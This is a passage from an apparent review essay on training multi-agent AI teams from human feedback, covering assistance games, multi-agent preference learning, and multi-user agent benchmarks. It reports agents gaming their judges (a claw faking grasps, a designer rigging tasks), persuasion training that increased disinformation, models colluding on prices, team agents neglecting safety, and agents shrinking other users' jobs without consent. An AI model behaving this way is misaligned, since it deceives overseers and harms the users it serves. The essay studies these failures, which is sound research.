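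Something similar has happened with human judges. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, describes a simulated claw that people judged through a single camera. The claw learned to look as if it was grasping an object without grasping it.

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to answer maths problems, and its reward was the average judgement of itself and three other models. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising.

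All of this evidence comes from single agents. A team probably makes the problem harder, because an agent's actions can have effects that its own judge doesn't observe. In the method of Dai and colleagues, for example, each judge observes one agent and its neighbours. A traffic light could get a good score from its judge by shifting its queue two junctions away, where another judge would observe the queue but attribute it to the wrong light.

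There is some evidence from systems with several agents, though no humans judged them during training. One example is PAIRED, which trains two agents on the same tasks while a third network designs the tasks. The designer is rewarded by how much the first agent outscores the second, which should favour tasks that are possible but still challenging for the second agent. Dharna and colleagues report that when the designer could change the resistance of a robot's joint while the robot moved, it learned to make the task easier for the first agent and harder for the second. Its reward rose, although the tasks no longer compared the agents fairly. The researchers never fully worked out how the designer told the two agents apart.

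In the other case, El and Zou (2025, *Moloch's Bargain*) trained language models to win over an audience with competing sales pitches, election messages or social media posts. Another language model played 20 audience members. They chose between messages without seeing the product description or other source material, so they had little chance of spotting a false claim. A separate model that could see the source then checked the messages for problems such as misrepresentation and disinformation.

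After training, problems became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem type. With one training method, the share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for one model but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for the other. In sales, the second model's rate of misrepresentation rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%. Real people preferred its new pitches to its old ones in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the pitches had become more persuasive to people as well as to the simulated audience. Competing for approval can therefore reward dishonesty, but these agents were rivals, and teammates may behave differently.

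The experiments described earlier, in which teams learned from judgements without any known human judges, couldn't show whether a team learns to mislead people.

### Learning the goal by helping

An assistance game removes the reward for impressing a judge. The agent's reward depends on what the person actually wants, but the agent doesn't know what that is and has to work it out while helping. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a Markov game with two players, a human $H$ and a robot $R$, who receive the same reward:

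$$J(\pi^H,\pi^R)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, R(s_t,a_t^H,a_t^R;\theta)\right]$$

The parameter $\theta$ describes the person's goal. Only the person sees it, but both players know how likely each possible goal was at the start. They also see each other's actions, so the robot can update its belief $b$ about the goal:

$$b_{t+1}(\theta)\propto b_t(\theta)\,\pi^H(a_t^H\mid s_t,b_t,\theta)$$

If someone who wants a tower is twice as likely to place a certain block as someone who wants a wall, seeing a person place that block doubles the odds that they want a tower rather than a wall.

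Because the person and the robot share a reward, the person has a reason to teach the robot. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the person values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1-\theta$. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples.

If the person makes two staples, they earn 1.02. A robot that expects people to do what is best for them at that moment would then conclude that the person clearly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, they earn 1.00 and the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the person gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1.

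An assistance game can still have a poor equilibrium. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) notes that such games belong to the same class as the game with A and B, since all players share one payoff. Suppose the robot takes two paperclips to mean "make staples" and two staples to mean "make paperclips". A person who only wants staples then has to make two paperclips and ends up with 90 staples instead of 92. Neither player gains by being the only one to abandon this backwards code.

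Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate the best pair of policies assuming that both players can agree on them beforehand, and leave the problem of reaching agreement to later work. That problem remains, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) stresses that what the robot learns from one action depends on the person's entire policy, including what the person would have done with a different goal.

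### Building houses in Minecraft

Early assistance games had only a handful of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with more than $10^{400}$, set in the building game Minecraft. A person sees the plan of a house as a transparent outline, while the assistant sees only the blocks and the person's actions. When either player places or breaks a block, both gain 1 point if the change brings the building closer to the plan and lose 1 point if it takes the building further from it.

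PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to build almost nothing, because an assistant that doesn't know the plan usually places the wrong block. Laidlaw and colleagues got slightly better results by rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, but they warn that such an assistant might stop the person from building in order to do the work itself.

The AssistanceZero algorithm separates guessing a person's plan from deciding what to do. A neural network with memory predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. The algorithm uses these predictions to simulate possible sequences of actions, then picks a promising one.

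Training also requires a model of the person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded only 18 building sessions by five people. A behaviour-cloned model predicted people's actions well but built too slowly, completing 41% of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for people. Combining the clone with planning raised its completion to 75%. Bakhtin and colleagues similarly improved on cloned Diplomacy players while keeping them human-like.

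They compared AssistanceZero with an assistant that first learned to predict building actions and then to imitate a human expert. In the human study, each of 16 people practised on a house and then built it four more times: alone, with each of the two AI assistants, and with a human expert, in varying order. The participants weren't told which assistant they had.

| Assistant | Blocks the simulated person placed or broke | Share of the house built by the assistant | Helpfulness rating from real people (out of 5) |
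|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Imitation of an expert | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | Not tested | Not tested | 4.0 |

People placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone (p < .05). They were also impressed by how it responded to corrections. For example, if it had built a wall too high and the person removed one or two of the extra blocks, it often removed the rest.

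This is good evidence that an agent can learn what a person wants by working with them, even when there are far too many possible goals to list. But it doesn't show that assistance games work better than learning from people's judgements, because Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test an assistant trained that way. They argue that people would find it hard to judge single actions, such as a step to the left. The imitating assistant was also a weak comparison, since it learned from only nine sessions with the expert.

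The goal was also unusually clear. Each person had a complete plan that never changed, and the reward counted blocks that matched it. Someone designing their own house might change their mind halfway through, or not know what they want until they see it. The study involved only one person and one assistant at a time, so it didn't test whether several assistants could agree on what the person wants and divide the work.

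Theory suggests that some of the difficulty will remain. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who play a game repeatedly. Its algorithms approach about 63% of what the best joint policy would have earned, and the paper proves that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable.

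A shared goal does not guarantee openness either. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) shows that in games where neither player sees everything, an assistant may have a reason to leave the person less informed than it could.

### One assistant for several people

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to a robot that serves several people with different goals. The people act first, which reveals something about their preferences, and the robot then maximises the sum of their payoffs. This brings back the problem of comparing one person's payoffs with another's. It also gives people a reason to mislead the robot by acting as if their preferences were stronger or different.

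However, to mislead the robot, people have to do work they don't really want to do. In a second paper, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) prove that people reveal their preferences honestly if they earn a large enough share of the total reward through their own work. Pretending is hardly worth it for a person who makes 90 items while the robot makes two. But if the person makes two and the robot makes 90, the person gives up very little by pretending and could change what the robot does with all 90. The condition is therefore harder to meet when the robot does most of the work.

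## Does this carry over to teams of language-model agents?

Many teams of agents now consist of language models that can use tools, such as a code editor or a booking system. Developers can improve these teams through training, which changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its responses. They can also use orchestration, which changes the agents' prompts, roles, tools or ways of exchanging messages but not the weights. Only studies of training can show whether agents learn to coordinate from people's feedback, but much of the recent evidence about these teams comes from studies of orchestration.

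### What language models bring with them

An Overcooked agent starts by acting at random, so it can learn about people only from its training partners. A language model has already picked up many human conventions from text. It can also read about other conventions, as in Chirra and colleagues' Hanabi experiment.

Language models can tell one another their plans and still fail to coordinate. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of 3 to 20 agents with different abilities in an online role-playing game. The best of four models completed 52.0% of the tasks. Communication broke down, agents confused their roles, and teams lost track of shared plans. The four models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini, which are much weaker than today's best, so current teams may do better.

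Discussion can also dilute good advice. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* describes self-organising teams that averaged the views of experts and non-experts instead of giving the experts more weight, and larger teams did this more. Averaging also made it harder for a hostile agent to mislead the team, so training agents to defer to experts could make teams easier to mislead.

Another difference is that the agents are often copies of one model. Suppose two copies face ten equally good levers, and each picks the leftmost 80% of the time and otherwise chooses evenly among the rest. They match about 64% of the time, compared with 10% for players who choose at random. But if the levers were ten software bugs and each agent had to fix a different one, both would choose the same bug about 64% of the time. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026) summarises experiments by the AI company Anthropic in which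 agents built on one model made very similar decisions. They got in one another's way, and in a simulated market they colluded on prices through public signals without talking to each other.

Teams of language-model agents still face the older difficulties, including assigning credit for a shared result. An agent may also have to work with another company's model, and each agent may serve a different person. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with clear inputs and outputs, but have trouble when they must treat each other as peers with their own goals.

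### Comparing a team's joint work

The closest counterpart to the preference methods for StarCraft and cooking teams is MAPL, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*, introduced for language models. Despite the name, it isn't a version of O-MAPL. In the decentralised form, two agents each do part of a task without seeing the other's work, and a program combines the parts. Training repeats three steps:

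1. The team and a comparator, such as an earlier version of the team, attempt the same tasks.
2. An annotator picks the better joint result for each task.
3. The agents learn from a selection of these comparisons.

There are two ways to carry out the last step. One, called MARLHF, fits a Bradley–Terry reward model $\hat R$ to the team's joint results. The team then makes $G$ attempts at each task, four in the experiments, and each attempt gets a score relative to the average:

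$$A^{(g)}=\hat R(\tau^{(g)})-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G}\hat R(\tau^{(k)})$$

If the predicted rewards are 5, 3, 2 and 2, the relative scores are 2, 0, −1 and −1. Training then makes each agent more likely to repeat its part of the first attempt and less likely to repeat its parts of the last two. A penalty keeps the agents close to the original models, much as Bakhtin and colleagues kept their Diplomacy agent close to human play.

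The other way, MADPO, skips the reward model. For agent $i$, let $m_i$ measure how far training has shifted its policy towards its part of the preferred result $\tau_w$ and away from its part of the rejected result $\tau_l$:

$$m_i=\log\frac{\pi^i(\tau_w^i)}{\pi^i_{\text{ref}}(\tau_w^i)}-\log\frac{\pi^i(\tau_l^i)}{\pi^i_{\text{ref}}(\tau_l^i)}$$

Here $\pi^i_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model. The agents act independently, so the shift for the whole team is the sum of these terms. Training minimises

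$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta\sum_i m_i}}$$

where $\eta$ is a constant. At each update, every agent's change gets the same weight, $1/(1+e^{\eta\sum_i m_i})$.

Neither method divides the credit between agents. If one agent writes a good main program and the other a clumsy helper function, a preference for the joint result reinforces both. MADPO's formula creates a further weakness. The weight starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.12 once $\eta\sum_i m_i$ reaches 2. If one agent has made the whole shift, the other's updates shrink just as much, even though it has learned nothing yet.

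Liu and colleagues tested the method on four tasks, with small models of 1.7 to 4 billion weights per agent:

- For summaries, one agent writes a short summary of a Reddit post and the other a detailed one.
- For code, one agent writes a helper function and the other writes the main function that calls it.
- For tool use, the agents divide up the function calls needed to answer a request.
- For travel, one agent plans transport and lodging and the other plans meals and sights.

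The table shows some of the results. The single agent in the last row is about as large as both team members together.

| Agents | Learned from | Summaries (score) | Code (% passed) | Tool use (% correct) | Travel (% passed) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two, working separately | No further training | 22.9 | 50.0 | 12.8 | 66.2 |
| Two, MARLHF | Comparisons | 86.3 | 61.0 | 22.7 | 70.5 |
| Two, MADPO | Comparisons | 92.9 | 58.8 | 15.6 | 41.5 |
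| Two, MAGRPO | True reward | 93.5 | 71.3 | 43.8 | 76.2 |
| One | Comparisons | 79.4 | 65.0 | 48.3 | 75.6 |

Learning from comparisons clearly improved the teams overall, although MADPO made the travel plans worse. The single agent still did better on these measures than either team that learned from comparisons, except on summaries. The team was faster at tool use because each member made about one call, while the single agent made 2.3. The MARLHF team also did better on a stricter travel test that added the budget and the traveller's wishes, passing 13.1% of the time compared with 5.6% for the single agent.

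The earlier lessons about coverage also apply to teams of language-model agents. With a fixed set of 80 comparisons, MARLHF got 7.5% of the tool calls right. Collecting the same number in four rounds, as the agents improved, raised this to 14.8%, and giving less weight to the older rounds raised it to 22.7%. Better examples didn't necessarily help. When the comparator could see everything that both agents saw, the share of code that passed fell from 61.0% to 20.3%. An agent can't copy a helper function that was fitted to the main program if it can't see that program.

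In these experiments, fixed scoring functions, not people, determined which result was better. The algorithm also used their scores to decide which comparisons to keep, and a person who only says which result is better doesn't supply those scores. But a human trial would be quick, since one person spending two minutes per comparison could judge 80 pairs in under three hours.

### Dividing credit in words

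*LangMARL* (Yao, Da and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent its own feedback. A language model reads the record of a whole game and describes how each agent helped or hurt the result. Further calls to a language model turn these comments into changes to each agent's prompt. The method is much like M³HF with a language model in place of the human commenter, except that it rewrites prompts instead of training on new rewards, so the weights never change.

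After five rounds of rewriting, teams scored 148.9 in Forced Coordination, against 138.5 for the best of seven other methods and 73.3 for agents with a fixed prompt to reason step by step. In Counter Circuit the scores were 77.8, 68.7 and 40.0. The agents chose goals such as fetching an onion, and a program worked out the moves, so these scores aren't comparable with those of agents that control every step. The competing methods differed in more than how they assigned credit, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from judging agents one by one.

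### Learning when to ask an expert

HILA, a framework by Yang and colleagues, trains language-model agents to decide when to solve a problem themselves and when to hand it to a human expert. The inner of its two loops trains this decision with GRPO, which scores each attempt against the average of a group of attempts, as MARLHF does. The reward includes a penalty for asking the expert.

Suppose such a reward gives 1 for a correct answer and subtracts 0.2 for asking an expert, who is right 95% of the time. Asking then earns 0.75 on average, so an agent that would be right 60% of the time on its own should ask, while one that would be right 90% of the time should not. If the penalty were 0.4, neither should ask. The designer therefore has to decide how large a penalty the expert's time justifies, and agents may ask too often or too rarely if that penalty is wrong.

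The outer loop turns the expert's answers into training examples, so the agents can learn to solve similar problems themselves. HARP's StarCraft agents, by contrast, don't learn from the help they receive.

HILA consistently outperformed other multi-agent systems on mathematics and problem-solving benchmarks. However, Yang and colleagues call the helper "a human expert" in their abstract and "external expertise" in their conclusion, and neither section mentions recruiting experts. Benchmark problems also have known answers, so a stored solution or a stronger model could stand in for a person. These results are therefore weak evidence about working with real experts, who take time to reply and sometimes make mistakes.

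### Well-trained agents in a group

Companies mostly train language models to please one user at a time. In *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2025) studied how agents trained this way behave in a group. Their agent steps in when members hold contradictory beliefs and prompts them to think again, but it doesn't answer the group's question.

One of the tasks is a well-known logic puzzle. Four cards show D, A, 4 and 7, and the group must choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right answer is A and 7. Suppose the group has chosen A and 4, and the agent suggests checking an odd number. The advice is sound, but the members may change it by adding 7 and keeping 4, which is still wrong.

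If the agent's policy $\pi^I$ picks message $a'$ in situation $s$, and the group's response $\pi^C$ turns it into $a$, the chance that $a$ takes effect is

$$P(a\mid s)=\sum_{a'}\pi^I(a'\mid s)\,\pi^C(a\mid s,a')$$

Nath and colleagues prove that several common methods of preference training, including the single-agent version of MADPO, leave out $\pi^C$. The resulting policy is optimal only if the group takes every message as meant. For example, suppose a short hint is worth 9 if understood and a longer one is worth 8, but either is worth 2 if misread. If the group misreads the short hint half the time and the longer one a tenth of the time, the short hint is worth 5.5 on average and the longer one 7.4. An agent that ignores misreadings chooses the short hint. Self-play agents in Overcooked have a similar fault when they expect a partner to play perfectly.

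In simulated discussions, an agent designed to cope with reinterpretation led groups to correct solutions significantly more often than agents trained with the common methods. But language models played the group members, and GPT-4o produced the preference labels. The only people involved in the labelling were two students, who compared 50 pairs of messages for each of two tasks as a check. For the card puzzle, the researchers expanded 6,000 labelled pairs to 68,618 by swapping the letters and numbers on the cards, which doesn't add any new ways for people to misunderstand a hint.

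The effects of safety training can also weaken when agents work in a group. *Aligning AI Teams* (Jones, 2026) compared single agents with teams on two software projects (a sepsis triage system and a news recommender) and ten consulting proposals. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the whole system was safe, and more likely to ignore a problem or treat it as someone else's responsibility. The gap between single agents and teams was not consistently smaller for more capable models.

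Making one agent responsible for safety reliably helped, and so did having a coordinator publish a document of safety requirements. Both change how the team is orchestrated, so the agents would presumably need them again in their next team. Letting the agents criticise one another's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably help.

### A separate agent for each user

The teams described so far share one goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, a project of the Anthropic Fellows Program, gave each simulated user a separate agent and made the agents share something scarce. They built four environments:

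- Researchers share a computing budget that is too small for all their jobs.
- Programmers want their changes merged into shared code before a release.
- Urgent patients need appointments at a clinic whose calendar is full.
- Friends place a group food order or book a trip through personal assistants.

The teams were compared with a coordinator, a single agent that serves everyone. The table gives results for two Claude models when agents could message one another. For the budget and the merge queue, the figures are percentages of the best achievable value. For the clinic, they show how often the agents both booked an urgent patient in time and rebooked the patient who had to move.

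| Environment | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the group orders and bookings, one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as separate agents did.

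The teams failed for different reasons in different environments. In the computing task, many agents in large teams never acted. With Sonnet 5, the share that ever did fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. With group orders, the problem was timing, because someone had nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the request in view when ordering only 47–67% of the time.

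The remedies also depended on the task. Adding a team lead helped with the computing budget, and a lead told to rank jobs by value did better than the coordinator in groups of four and eight. But letting only a lead place group orders made almost no difference. When the researchers reran orders that had failed with Opus 5, 45.5% succeeded with no change and 47.4% succeeded with a lead. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73.1%.

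At the clinic, strict instructions to book urgent patients the same day and act on information from any caller raised Opus 5's success rate to 95.3%. The coordinator's 84.3% seems to come from runs without those instructions, so a coordinator with them might do as well. More communication didn't reliably help either. In a matched comparison, Opus 5 agents at the clinic did better without direct messages (81.0%) than with them (69.5%), because they could still read shared patient notes.

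A good group result can also hide bad treatment of individual users. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually had higher scores, so training these agents on the group's score could teach them to interfere more.

The users were all simulated and described their needs honestly. Real users who know that a lead ranks jobs by importance have a reason to exaggerate how important their own jobs are, as in assistance games with several people. Language models judged whether agents had consent and whether they made things up, and the researchers did not check those judgements against people's. This doesn't affect the table, because the main outcomes came from logs.

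Three of the environments, with 74 scenarios, make up the benchmark MAMUBench. All the remedies so far are orchestration, so researchers could use the benchmark to test whether training on feedback from several users helps. It is expensive to use, though, because running each scenario once with a team of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

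Giving everyone the same agent also has limits. In tests of *Org-Agent* (2026), a plain GPT-4o-mini agent lost 4.58 points on a meeting task for each additional user, while a system built to handle several users lost 1.67. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, but the result illustrates that a coordinator also has to keep track of conflicting requests.

### When a computer can check the work

Some teams need no human judge because a program can check whether they have succeeded. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Dozens of agents directed by a researcher had taken 11 days to write an earlier proof. The new team used a third as many output tokens and wrote a proof one-seventh as long.

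People still prepared the work by giving the agents 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof. They also made one agent the lead and the other 999 its helpers. But nobody steered the agents during the run or compared their attempts, because a grader checked each proof. The agents claimed tasks and shared notes through a database. For safety, a classifier checked every command and file edit beforehand, and a monitor reviewed the agents' actions afterwards.

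This setup orchestrated a finished model, so it doesn't show that the agents learned to work as a team from the grader. In a training example from Liu and colleagues, the best team passed 75.2% of the coding tasks when a program supplied the true reward, while the decentralised team that learned from comparisons with MARLHF passed 61.0%. If tests can measure everything people want from the code, there is little reason to replace them with comparisons. Such tests are much harder to write for a clinic, where someone has to decide whose appointment should move.

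Even with automatic checks, a team may not be worth its cost. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams on a programming benchmark, using GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each at two levels of reasoning effort. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and the difference in score was statistically significant in only one of the four settings.

Laboratories have disclosed much less about training agents together. *How Kimi, Cursor, and Chroma Train Agentic Models with RL* (2026) describes how Moonshot AI used reinforcement learning to teach its Kimi K2.5 model to split a task among parallel sub-agents. The coding company Cursor trains its Composer 2 model on production traffic, so users contribute to training as they work. However, Composer 2 isn't a team with a shared result to judge. No laboratory appears to have published an account of training a team on people's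 comparisons of its joint behaviour.
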